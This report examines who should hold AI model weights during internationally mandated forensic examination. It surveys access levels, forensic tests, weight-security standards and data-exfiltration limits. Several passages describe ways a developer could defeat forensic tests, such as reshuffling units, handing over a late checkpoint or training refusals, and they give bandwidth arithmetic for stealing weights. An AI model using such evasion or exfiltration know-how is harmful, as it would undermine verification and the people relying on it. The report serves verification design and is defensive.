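# Custody of and Access to AI Model Weights for Internationally Mandated Forensic Analysis

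## What mandated forensic analysis of weights is, and why custody is disputed

Forensic analysis of model weights examines a finished AI model for evidence of how its developer trained it. An international agreement could make this compulsory. A developer would declare how it had trained a model, and examiners from outside the country would study the model and report whether it matched the declaration. No international agreement in force requires this, but research groups have drafted agreements that would need it or something similar. Putting one into practice would require deciding who holds the weights while the examiners work and whose machines they use.

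### The file and what a copy is worth

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve a model's output. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Current systems have "hundreds of billions to trillions" of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to AI far smarter than people. The reference model in this report has one trillion weights at two bytes each, so its file is two terabytes (10^12 × 2 bytes) and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

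A copy of that file does nearly everything the original does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the cost of training even a middling system at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Someone who takes a copy avoids that cost and needs only the code that runs the model and enough chips to hold it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them hold the reference model. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. At that price, the hardware to hold the model costs roughly $780,000, plus some more for working memory.

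The copy comes without the training data, the training code or the staff who know why earlier attempts failed, so its new holder might struggle to build the next model. But the holder can train the copy further, and the developer's safety training offers little protection. MIRI writes in its *Summary* of its work on verification mechanisms that no defense yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around the developer's rules for how the model should behave. Nor can anyone recall copies already in circulation. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people using models whose weights are public, and try only to limit large-scale further training.

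### What an examiner would look for

An examiner would want to know how much computation went into the model, what data and procedure the developer used to train it, and whether it descends from an earlier model. These facts might determine whether an agreement allows the model. The MIRI draft, for example, sets limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. For further training of a model that predates the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23.

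Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The run is lawful with approval if it started from random numbers but a violation if it started from an older model, so an examiner has to establish which it was. The draft also limits supervised runs to an approved list of training techniques and requires the developer to hand over all training code and data for review beforehand, so an examiner can test the weights against what was declared. Some of these checks need only the model's outputs, while others need the freedom to run any computation on the weights.

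The method has two weaknesses. First, Harack and colleagues point out that proving a negative takes far more evidence than proving a positive. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it has no such easy way to show that it lacks one. Similarly, traces of a forbidden dataset are evidence that it was used, but finding none may only mean that the examiner looked in the wrong way. Second, examining one model tells the examiner nothing about another model in an undeclared building.

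The other weakness is timing. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that a regime supplies information but no warning if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Analysis of a finished model has this problem. Late findings can still serve two purposes of verification that Harack and colleagues list alongside detection. One is deterrence, since a developer who expects exposure has less reason to cheat, and the other is reassurance, since an honest developer gets an official way to show its honesty. Examiners could also start the analysis earlier by studying checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the weights that a developer saves during training.

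### The parties and their fears

The inspecting body is the international organization, or the team acting for it, that carries out the analysis. It may be less neutral than the name suggests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, describes an example verification authority as a technical body that certain signatory countries staff with their own representatives. One risk for such a body is that a developer will show it a substitute model. Another is that its staff will leave for AI companies, since people who have spent months examining one company's model would be attractive hires for its competitors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000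 to $3 million.

The developer fears that others will obtain the weights or learn about its methods from them. Its home state, whose law and security services govern it, fears that a rival will gain a model it could not have built so soon, or will learn about military and intelligence work that uses the same model. The home state can also restrict access by law. US export law, for instance, can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export that requires a license. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement would give up the US lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information through verification.

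Rival states fear that the developer is cheating with its government's help and that the examiners will miss it, so they ask for deeper access. But the larger rival states have developers of their own, and will have to grant others the same access they demand.

### Three arrangements

The developer could give a copy of the weights to the inspecting body, which would load it onto machines that it owns and guards. The body would then have custody, meaning physical and legal control over the copy and the hardware that holds it. Its examiners could run any computation, repeat it, and run new analyses months later if new questions arose. The body would delete the copy when the case closed.

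Examiners could instead analyze the weights at the developer's site. The weights would stay on the developer's machines, and the examiners would work under supervision and leave with their findings. A variant is the jointly guarded cluster, a small computing facility where the inspecting body secures the machines and the inspected side secures the perimeter. In both cases, the two sides would agree on an output limit, a cap on how much data may leave the site.

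Alternatively, the examiners could work remotely, sending programs for the developer's side to run on the weights and receiving the results. To keep the machine's operator from tampering or looking inside, the two sides could use an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents are meant to be hidden from the operator. The hardware would issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. MIRI describes a version for capability tests in which the enclave runs only code that both sides have approved and the verifier checks that the weights under test match those in use.

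### Transparency against security

Harack and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state that wants to prove its compliance has to reveal information that can leave it less secure. Inspectors who count warheads at a military base also see how the base works and where it is weak.

In their account, the severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how sensitive the information is. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to governments that wanted to attack his regime. The severity also depends on how much the inspectors see beyond what they need to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would mean gathering information about the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets. A check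 that revealed only compliance might carry no tradeoff. Finally, the severity depends on what the other side already knows. If its spies have everything an inspection could expose, the inspection does no further harm.

Custody of weights is disputed for several reasons. Weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Inspectors may need only a single number, such as the FLOP total, but the file that might provide it contains the whole product. Outsiders also know little before an inspection, because a satellite can show the size of a data center but not what the chips inside are computing.

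Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-center computations, but could after five years of serious effort, using special verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked and trust. They also expect that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would usually protect commercial secrets too. That seems right for methods that keep the weights hidden, but it does not reassure a developer that has to hand its weights over.

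Daley is more doubtful. He asks for "filterability", a design in which evidence of compliance can be separated from all other information and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He writes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build this against a hostile state. He also describes a spiral in which a state restricts access because it fears espionage, the restrictions leave the other side in doubt, and the other side demands more access. Daley is writing about monitoring chips, where the evidence might be a log of how operators used them. Separation is harder with weights because the examiner has to compute on the secret itself, so only the information leaving the examination can be filtered.

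### How weights differ from nuclear material

Most people who design AI inspections draw on the nuclear precedent, and part of it applies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, by the agency's figures. That works because uranium is in one place at a time. If someone takes a kilogram, the store is a kilogram short, and returning it restores the original situation. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the gate. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Two terabytes of model weights can leave a site without any such vehicle.

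Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterward to show that a copy was made. Deletion is even harder to verify. Observers can confirm that technicians wiped every drive on a list, but inspecting those drives can't show whether somebody made another copy earlier. Harack and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to show credibly that data has not been copied. A developer that lends its weights to an inspecting body should therefore plan for the possibility that a copy will stay outside its control permanently.

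Lending the weights becomes riskier over time. Chemical inspection procedures from 1997 largely still work, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Daley warns that an inspected state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools. A retained copy of the weights is an especially rich form of such data, and methods for analyzing it will probably improve.

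### What a mandate might demand: the MIRI draft

The draft of November 2025 is a proposal by private researchers. It said that the political will for it did not exist, and the version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in conference proceedings in July 2026 repeated this. Work since the first draft has mostly compared or extended such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight of them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from late November 2026 with American and Chinese authors, concluded that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research and testing. None of these proposals is treaty law, and the European Union's powers over models are limited to its own market.

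The draft would create a Coalition Technical Body, under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Before any supervised training run, inspectors representing both countries would have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not remove storage devices or data. But the inspected state would have to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final trained model, so the weights could still leave the site. The technical body's officials could then test the model at the body's own facilities or in a monitored cluster. The stated purpose of these tests is to decide whether the agreement's limits need changing. Checking a developer's past declarations against its weights would go beyond that purpose, though the phrase "evaluations and other tests" may allow it.

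The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. For suspected violations, it provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. Both the accusing and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. Each inspection also needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let anomalies in computing data trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have historically not called for them when a great power backed the violator.

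The draft leaves many practical details to unwritten annexes. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends that choice by pointing to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the specifics of inspection separately with the IAEA. But Articles XIII and X of the 2025 draft don't refer to each other, and that gap is too large to leave to an annex. Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, while Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If weights count as information, the technical body would have to give both governments any model a developer sends it.

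## Deciding what access each forensic question needs

That clause would matter less if examiners could work without receiving the weights, but whether they can depends on what they want to know. Weights alone are good evidence of a model's size, its descent from a known model and later changes to it. They are poor evidence of training compute, training data and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so examiners also need logs, checkpoints or data for those questions.

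### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of access that later papers have mostly kept. With black-box access, an examiner chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) or some activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it works through a text). White-box access is complete, so the examiner can read and copy the weights, run any computation on them, and train the model further. "De facto white-box" access, one level below, lets the examiner run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights.

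Casper and colleagues also list the techniques that each kind of access permits. Copying the weights is the only one that needs full rather than de facto white-box access, so taking custody doesn't by itself make any new analysis possible. Its advantage is that nobody can interrupt the work or refuse to run the next program. They put training code, data and documentation in a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access.

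Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information about the model), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They count further training on the examiner's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. AL3 covers activations, gradients (how a small change in each weight would affect the result) and training with a custom objective. Its definition doesn't mention copying the weights, so AL3 amounts to de facto white-box access. Two governments could agree on "white-box access" and mean different things by it, so an agreement would do better to list the permitted operations.

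As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the forensic results below come from models with public weights and fewer than ten billion parameters, while the reference model has a trillion.

### How large the model is and how much compute it took

An examiner with a model's weights can count them exactly, but one with only its outputs has to estimate the number. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from the model's answers to 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the fact, and storage takes weights. Li fitted a curve of accuracy against size on 93 open-weight models. When the curve was used to predict the size of models left out of the fit, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The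 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three either way, which for the reference model is roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion weights. Refusals also lower the score, so a developer that wanted its model to look small could train it to decline obscure questions.

Compute is harder, because size supplies only half of the standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so for them N counts only the active weights. An examiner can get N from the weights and the code that runs them, but the weights don't record D.

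*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists two models with eight billion weights each. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the other on 36 trillion, using 1.7 × 10^24. The MIRI draft would require supervision for the first run and prohibit the second, but the two weight files are about the same size. More training usually improves performance, but so do cleaner data and distillation, so a high score wouldn't prove to an examiner that a model had a long training run.

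Later stages of training add compute that is even less visible. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each prompt and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute needed to write each token of those answers, score it with a reference model and update the weights. By the usual rule, this takes about 10N operations per token (2N + 2N + 6N). The total depends on how many prompts the developer used, how many answers the model wrote to each and how long those answers were, and only the training records hold those numbers.

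Distillation can also require compute to run the teacher, the model whose outputs the student learns from. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts this as 2 operations per teacher weight for each token the teacher scores. If a trillion-weight teacher used all its weights to score text for an eight-billion-weight student, the scoring would take about forty times as much compute as training the student.

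Developers don't agree on which training stages to count. The technical report for *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model released in November, leaves reinforcement learning out of its own figure and warns that the stages counted differ among the models it compares. A declared total is of little use until an agreement specifies what it includes. The examiner then needs the developer's training logs and evidence to check them against, such as intermediate checkpoints or records from the chips.

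### Whether the model descends from another model

Access to weights is most useful for determining whether one model descends from another. The leading method, from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), relies on the order of the units within each layer. A layer contains thousands of units, and anyone can reorder them without changing what the model does. Training starts from random numbers, so the resulting order is arbitrary. If two developers trained their models separately, unit 17 in one model should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit, but if one model descends from the other, units in the same position will still be similar.

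The test pairs each unit in the first model with its closest match in the second, measures how far the pairing follows the original order, and combines the results across layers. It gives an exact p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a match if the two models had independent random starts. Zhu and colleagues ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share one architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including one where the later developer had trained the descendant on a further 750 billion tokens. It also did not flag as related two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

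A developer who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In the networks they studied, each unit receives its input through two sets of weights, and any shuffle that preserves the model's behavior must move both together. The second version pairs the two models' units twice, once from each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs of models. It still found the link when the researchers retrained single layers from scratch, and it works between models of different shapes. They also used it to identify which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

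Some weight comparisons are less reliable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that some existing fingerprints mostly track how similar two models' training data were, and that they fail when a developer continues training a model on very different text. The paper also proposes a fingerprint based on a model's random starting weights, which still worked after such training.

Zhu and colleagues' test needs the weights of both models, so a clean result covers only the ancestors the examiner had on hand. This matters for the declared run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP discussed earlier, whose legality depends on its starting point. The examiner can compare the model with every public model and every one the developer admits to owning, but would miss an ancestor that the developer kept secret or stole. If the agreement required developers to keep their random starting weights, the examiner could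 test for a link to those weights instead of trying to prove that no hidden ancestor exists, which is impossible. Nobody seems to have tried this as a verification procedure.

The other limit, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out, is that a weight comparison of this type is symmetric, so it shows that two models share an ancestor but not which came first. Dated checkpoints or commitments would settle the order.

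If the developer allows only black-box access, the examiner can still compare models' outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) did this for over 600 models of up to four billion weights in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Their test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. That might be accurate enough for enforcing software licenses, but a treaty's inspecting body would soon lose credibility if one in every ten or twenty of its accusations were false.

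### Whether the developer distilled it from another model's outputs

A distilled student learns from its teacher's text and inherits none of its weights. Zhu and colleagues' test treats such a pair as independent by definition, and distilled students scored near zero in Thakur and Khoury's experiments. An examiner with only white-box access, even if it is complete, is therefore poorly equipped to detect distillation. However, in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a student's weights to construct revealing test inputs, but for image models rather than language models.

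For language models, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint. The method collects each candidate teacher's answers to public prompts, then measures how much more probable each answer is under the suspect model than under the earlier checkpoint. Training on a teacher's outputs makes that teacher's answers more probable, so the true teacher should show the largest gain. Without subtracting the checkpoint's probabilities, the method never identified the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers in the experiment, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

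With the subtraction, the method identified the right teacher almost every time, both for 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves and for seven public models. It was less reliable at detecting whether distillation had happened at all. Accuracy was 83% when the test was calibrated on other students of the same teacher and 61% when it was not, compared with 50% for guessing. An inspecting body would usually need to establish whether distillation happened, since a developer under suspicion will deny that there was any teacher.

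The method also depends on the teacher's written-out reasoning, which other people control. When Rawat and colleagues hid this reasoning and kept only the final answers, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Developers of closed models often show users only a summary of the reasoning, so the examiner might need the teacher's developer to cooperate as well.

The choice of checkpoint matters just as much. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on twelve public descendants of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On mathematics prompts, the method detected all twelve with the right checkpoint but only three with a checkpoint saved after the distillation. A dishonest developer could exploit this by handing over a checkpoint saved slightly too late. On everyday conversation prompts,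 the method detected at most four of the twelve, even with the right checkpoint.

Jang and colleagues' own method needs less access and did better. It counts recurring grammatical patterns in the suspect model's outputs and tests whether they are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. It identified the right teacher for all twelve models on all four sets of prompts. But it can only choose among the candidates it is given, it doesn't reliably distinguish the teacher from close relatives, and further fine-tuning can erase the trace. Jang and colleagues warn that a failure to detect distillation doesn't establish that none took place.

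A more expensive approach might give firmer verdicts, but the examiner would need a budget for training models. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others without it, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They detected every distilled model at a false-alarm rate of 2%, in a test with one teacher and one type of student.

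### Whether given data were in the training set

Researchers call this problem membership inference. A model tends to predict text it trained on better than unseen text, so an examiner looks for documents that the model predicts unusually well. This requires token probabilities, so Tlaie and Farrell (2025) class it as a grey-box technique in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. Again, though, plenty of text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. Rawat and colleagues describe membership inference on modern language models as difficult, and the standard scores did badly at their related task of finding a teacher. A checkpoint from before the suspected training helps here for the same reason it helps in finding a teacher.

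The developer's training record helps the examiner a lot. A model memorizes documents from late in its training somewhat better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to build an exact test. If the pattern of memorization follows the order in the record, then the model, or an ancestor of it, was trained in that order. The test gives a p-value, not a general accuracy rate. It can run on part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so the developer can keep the rest private. Some versions of the test need a lot of text from the model, and others need extra models trained for comparison.

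This test can confirm a declaration but can't show that it is complete. A developer could declare the true order of 95% of its data, omit a forbidden 5%, and still pass. The data review in the MIRI draft would give examiners a record of the data they know about. The weights offer only weak evidence of whether a developer used a dataset it denies using, and more access to them doesn't obviously help.

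### Whether someone altered the model after training

A commitment answers the narrowest version of this question, whether the file has changed at all. If the developer lodged a hash of the file when training ended, investigators can compare it with a hash of the current file. But as Thakur and Khoury note, any modification changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the developer converted the file to a more compact number format or secretly trained the model for months.

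To tell those apart, the examiner has to compare the weights with an earlier version. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that does this by sampling blocks of weights. The positions are fixed by each matrix's place in the network, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape at the same points. It then compares the samples, along with other statistics, and sorts the suspect model into one of eight classes, including exact copy, compressed copy, fine-tuned version, merger of several models and no match. On 15 public models with documented histories, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

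The signal is very clear in easy cases. A copy compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 for similarity to its original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. When someone had blended several models into one, the tool could recover the proportions, in one case to within 0.011 of the published values. The tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes from a 15-gigabyte model, so the examiner doesn't have to hold the whole file. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that it would withstand a determined adversary, and they cite attacks that have beaten fingerprints once thought robust.

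Outputs alone can reveal some changes. Li cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't match the published weights. But Li also cites a finding that tests on output text miss compression about half the time.

Even a perfect comparison shows only that the weights changed and roughly by how much. The examiner has to run the two versions side by side to learn what the change did. Determining whether it broke the draft's limit on further training of older models requires the logs again, because a small change in the weights doesn't prove that the training used little compute.

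### Freedom to follow a surprise

The ladder doesn't account for how many times an examiner can run a test, look at the result and choose another. Suppose the approved code includes the simpler version of Zhu and colleagues' test, and it finds no link between the declared model and an older one. Another approved program shows that the two models' weight matrices have nearly the same singular values, which don't change when a matrix's rows are reordered. Bin Adil and Aamir treat that combination as an anomaly worth reporting, since disguised descent could produce it. The obvious next step is the shuffle-proof test, then perhaps a layer-by-layer comparison to trace where each part came from. If the two sides fixed the list of programs before the visit without these tests, the examiner is left with a suspicion that nobody can confirm or clear, which also hurts an honest developer.

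An examiner limited to pre-approved code therefore has grey-box access with a wider choice of analyses, not de facto white-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense, whatever the agreement calls it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. It also concludes that the two highest of its four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible, and that auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. A treaty examiner who suspects a state of helping a developer to cheat needs assurance close to that highest level.

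Time limits have the same effect as code limits. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. If each new program took five business days to approve, a 20-day examination would allow at most four rounds and leave no time to think about the results.

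Developers have good reason to want examiners to run only approved code, whether or not it runs in an enclave, because an unrestricted program could hide pieces of the weights in its results. One compromise would be to approve a library of basic operations in advance, let examiners combine them freely within the output limit, and promise a decision on any other code within a day. Without an arrangement like this, the access in the table below is less useful than it appears.

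| Question | Minimum access for a useful answer | Extra material |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the model? | De facto white-box for an exact count; black-box to within a factor of about three | The code that runs the model, to find how many weights are active per token |
| How much compute did it take? | No level of model access is enough | Logs of tokens and reinforcement-learning answers; checkpoints or chip records to check them |
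| Does it descend from another model? | De facto white-box | Weights of each suspected ancestor; dated checkpoints to show direction |
| Did the developer distill it from another model? | Black-box to name a likely teacher; grey-box to add a test against a checkpoint | Candidate teachers' outputs, with their reasoning; a checkpoint from before the suspected distillation |
| Were given data in the training set? | Grey-box | The data, and the order in which the model saw them; a checkpoint from before the suspected training |
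| Did someone alter it after training? | De facto white-box | The earlier version's weights; a commitment shows only that something changed |

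## Estimating what could be stolen or leaked

Giving examiners enough access to answer a forensic question also exposes information they don't need. Theft or leaks could expose the weights, the developer's commercial secrets (such as the training method and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers), and security information (such as what the model can do or where its safeguards are weak). These losses harm different people, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent another.

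### What each loss is worth

A thief can run stolen weights immediately. Stolen training methods have to be used to train a model first, but they can be reused for every later one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that was one year behind and obtained all the missing methods would gain as much as if it had nearly tripled its chips, though it would still need chips, data and engineers. A rival state with strong developers might therefore prefer the methods, while a state with none would prefer the weights. An international forensic team could include people from both kinds of state.

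Whoever takes the weights also gets some of the secrets. RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Stolen or leaked security information can harm people who have no connection to the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn how to get around them, and that leaking this knowledge would help attackers. Examiners on site may also see how the developer guards its systems.

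Forensic examiners don't have to keep the weights, and they don't need most security information, because they can answer questions about compute, data and descent without defeating any safeguards. An agreement could leave out tests that defeat safeguards, although the capability tests in the MIRI draft would reintroduce them. Commercial secrets are harder to protect, because examiners have to check the number of training tokens, the choice of data and the training procedure, which are what the developer most wants to hide.

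### Attackers and security levels

Most discussions of weight security use the scale that RAND published in 2024. It sorts attacks into five classes by the effort behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
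| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

Each of the five security levels matches a class of attack. A system at level 3 can probably stop a class 3 attack, and one at level 4 can probably stop most class 4 attacks. At level 5, someone "could plausibly" claim only that the system stops most class 5 attacks. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year.

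The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts. They largely agreed about what classes 1 to 3 can do, but much less about classes 4 and 5, which matter when states inspect each other. RAND also assumed a foreign attacker working in secret, and warned that weights are much harder to protect from the intelligence services of the country where they are held. An inspecting body that holds weights should therefore consider threats from its host government as well as from hackers.

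Two of RAND's 38 routes to theft apply directly to inspections. One is "organizationally approved access", which every inspection involves by design. The other is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which an inspection creates whenever a copy leaves the developer's systems.

The class sizes are also going out of date, because AI now does some of the attackers' work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on laboratory security in 2026, reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If ten people with AI agents can do what took a hundred in 2024, a level 3 laboratory faces class 4 attacks from many more groups. An agreement that requires a security level should therefore also require regular break-in tests.

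### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

The same commentary puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, enough to stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. This is an outside estimate, not an audit result, but it fits one developer's stated aims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes the policy of Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude. Its security standard was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against states that devise new attacks for one target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for those.

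Anthropic also had several lapses in early 2026, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes. In March the company accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and later the source code of its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. However, Anthropic had begun to limit outgoing data and to allow only approved programs to run. Both are level 4 measures, though level 4 calls for enforcing the data limit in hardware, and Anthropic enforced it in the network.

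Another intrusion came to light in October. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The agents belonged to a security startup, Cathedral, which said they had found paths into the sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed limited access and said the agents had not reached weights or source code.

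The incident is therefore weak evidence about the safety of weights, but better evidence about the other two losses, because staff discuss methods and weaknesses in ordinary messages and documents. An examination would produce many of these, including schedules, draft findings and arguments over what the examiners may see. Both sides would have to keep this correspondence off their normal office systems.

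Work on stronger protection is at an early stage. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants level 5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Weights would stay in isolated zones on a network with no outside connection, and only signed code could run there. In Britain, two government bodies and the National Cyber Security Centre have begun a joint research programme. In January, they used the UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), to ask companies and researchers for ideas in eight areas, including how to prevent the copying of weights, confirm that a machine is running the approved weights, and stop a model's answers from revealing how it works. The call did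 not offer contracts.

A developer might reasonably object that an inspection adds risk, and its home state might reply that the weights were never safe. A simple formula combines the two points. Let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from the developer in a given year, and q the chance that someone steals them through the examination. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

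1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Nobody has good figures for p or q, so these are only for illustration. If p is 10% and q is 1%, the total risk is 10.9%, so the examination adds little. If q is also 10%, the total is 19%. But if the developer improves its security until p is 1%, an examination with a q of 1% almost doubles the risk. Inspectors will therefore have to improve their own security as developers improve theirs.

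### How much can leave, and how fast

For weights, part of the risk is easy to calculate. A file of S bytes takes 8S/R seconds to send over a connection that carries R bits per second. The reference model's weights take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centers, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

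A thief could take a compressed copy instead of the full file. Storing each weight in four bits reduces the file to a quarter of its original size, and the copy often works nearly as well. Transferring it would take under 7 minutes on the fast connection and 46 days on the slow one. A 20-business-day examination lasts about 28 calendar days. If the slow connection stayed open day and night, a thief could transfer 302 gigabytes in that time, which is 15% of the original file but 60% of the compressed copy. The agreement should therefore limit the total amount of data transferred as well as the speed.

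Suppose the cap is one megabyte for the whole examination. That is one two-millionth of the file, or 500,000 weights out of a trillion. A thief would need 500,000 such examinations to get even the compressed copy. The examiner's code can't get around this limit, however clever it is, because a megabyte can't carry more than a megabyte of information. For the same reason, Thiergart and colleagues want physical limits on the bandwidth out of the zones that hold weights, so that a thief who defeats every other defense still can't get the file out.

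The cap does not cover every route out, so guards still have to search people for drives. The cap would also have to be far lower if only part of the file were secret. If a developer had adapted a public model by training a small add-on, for example, the secret part might take up only a few megabytes.

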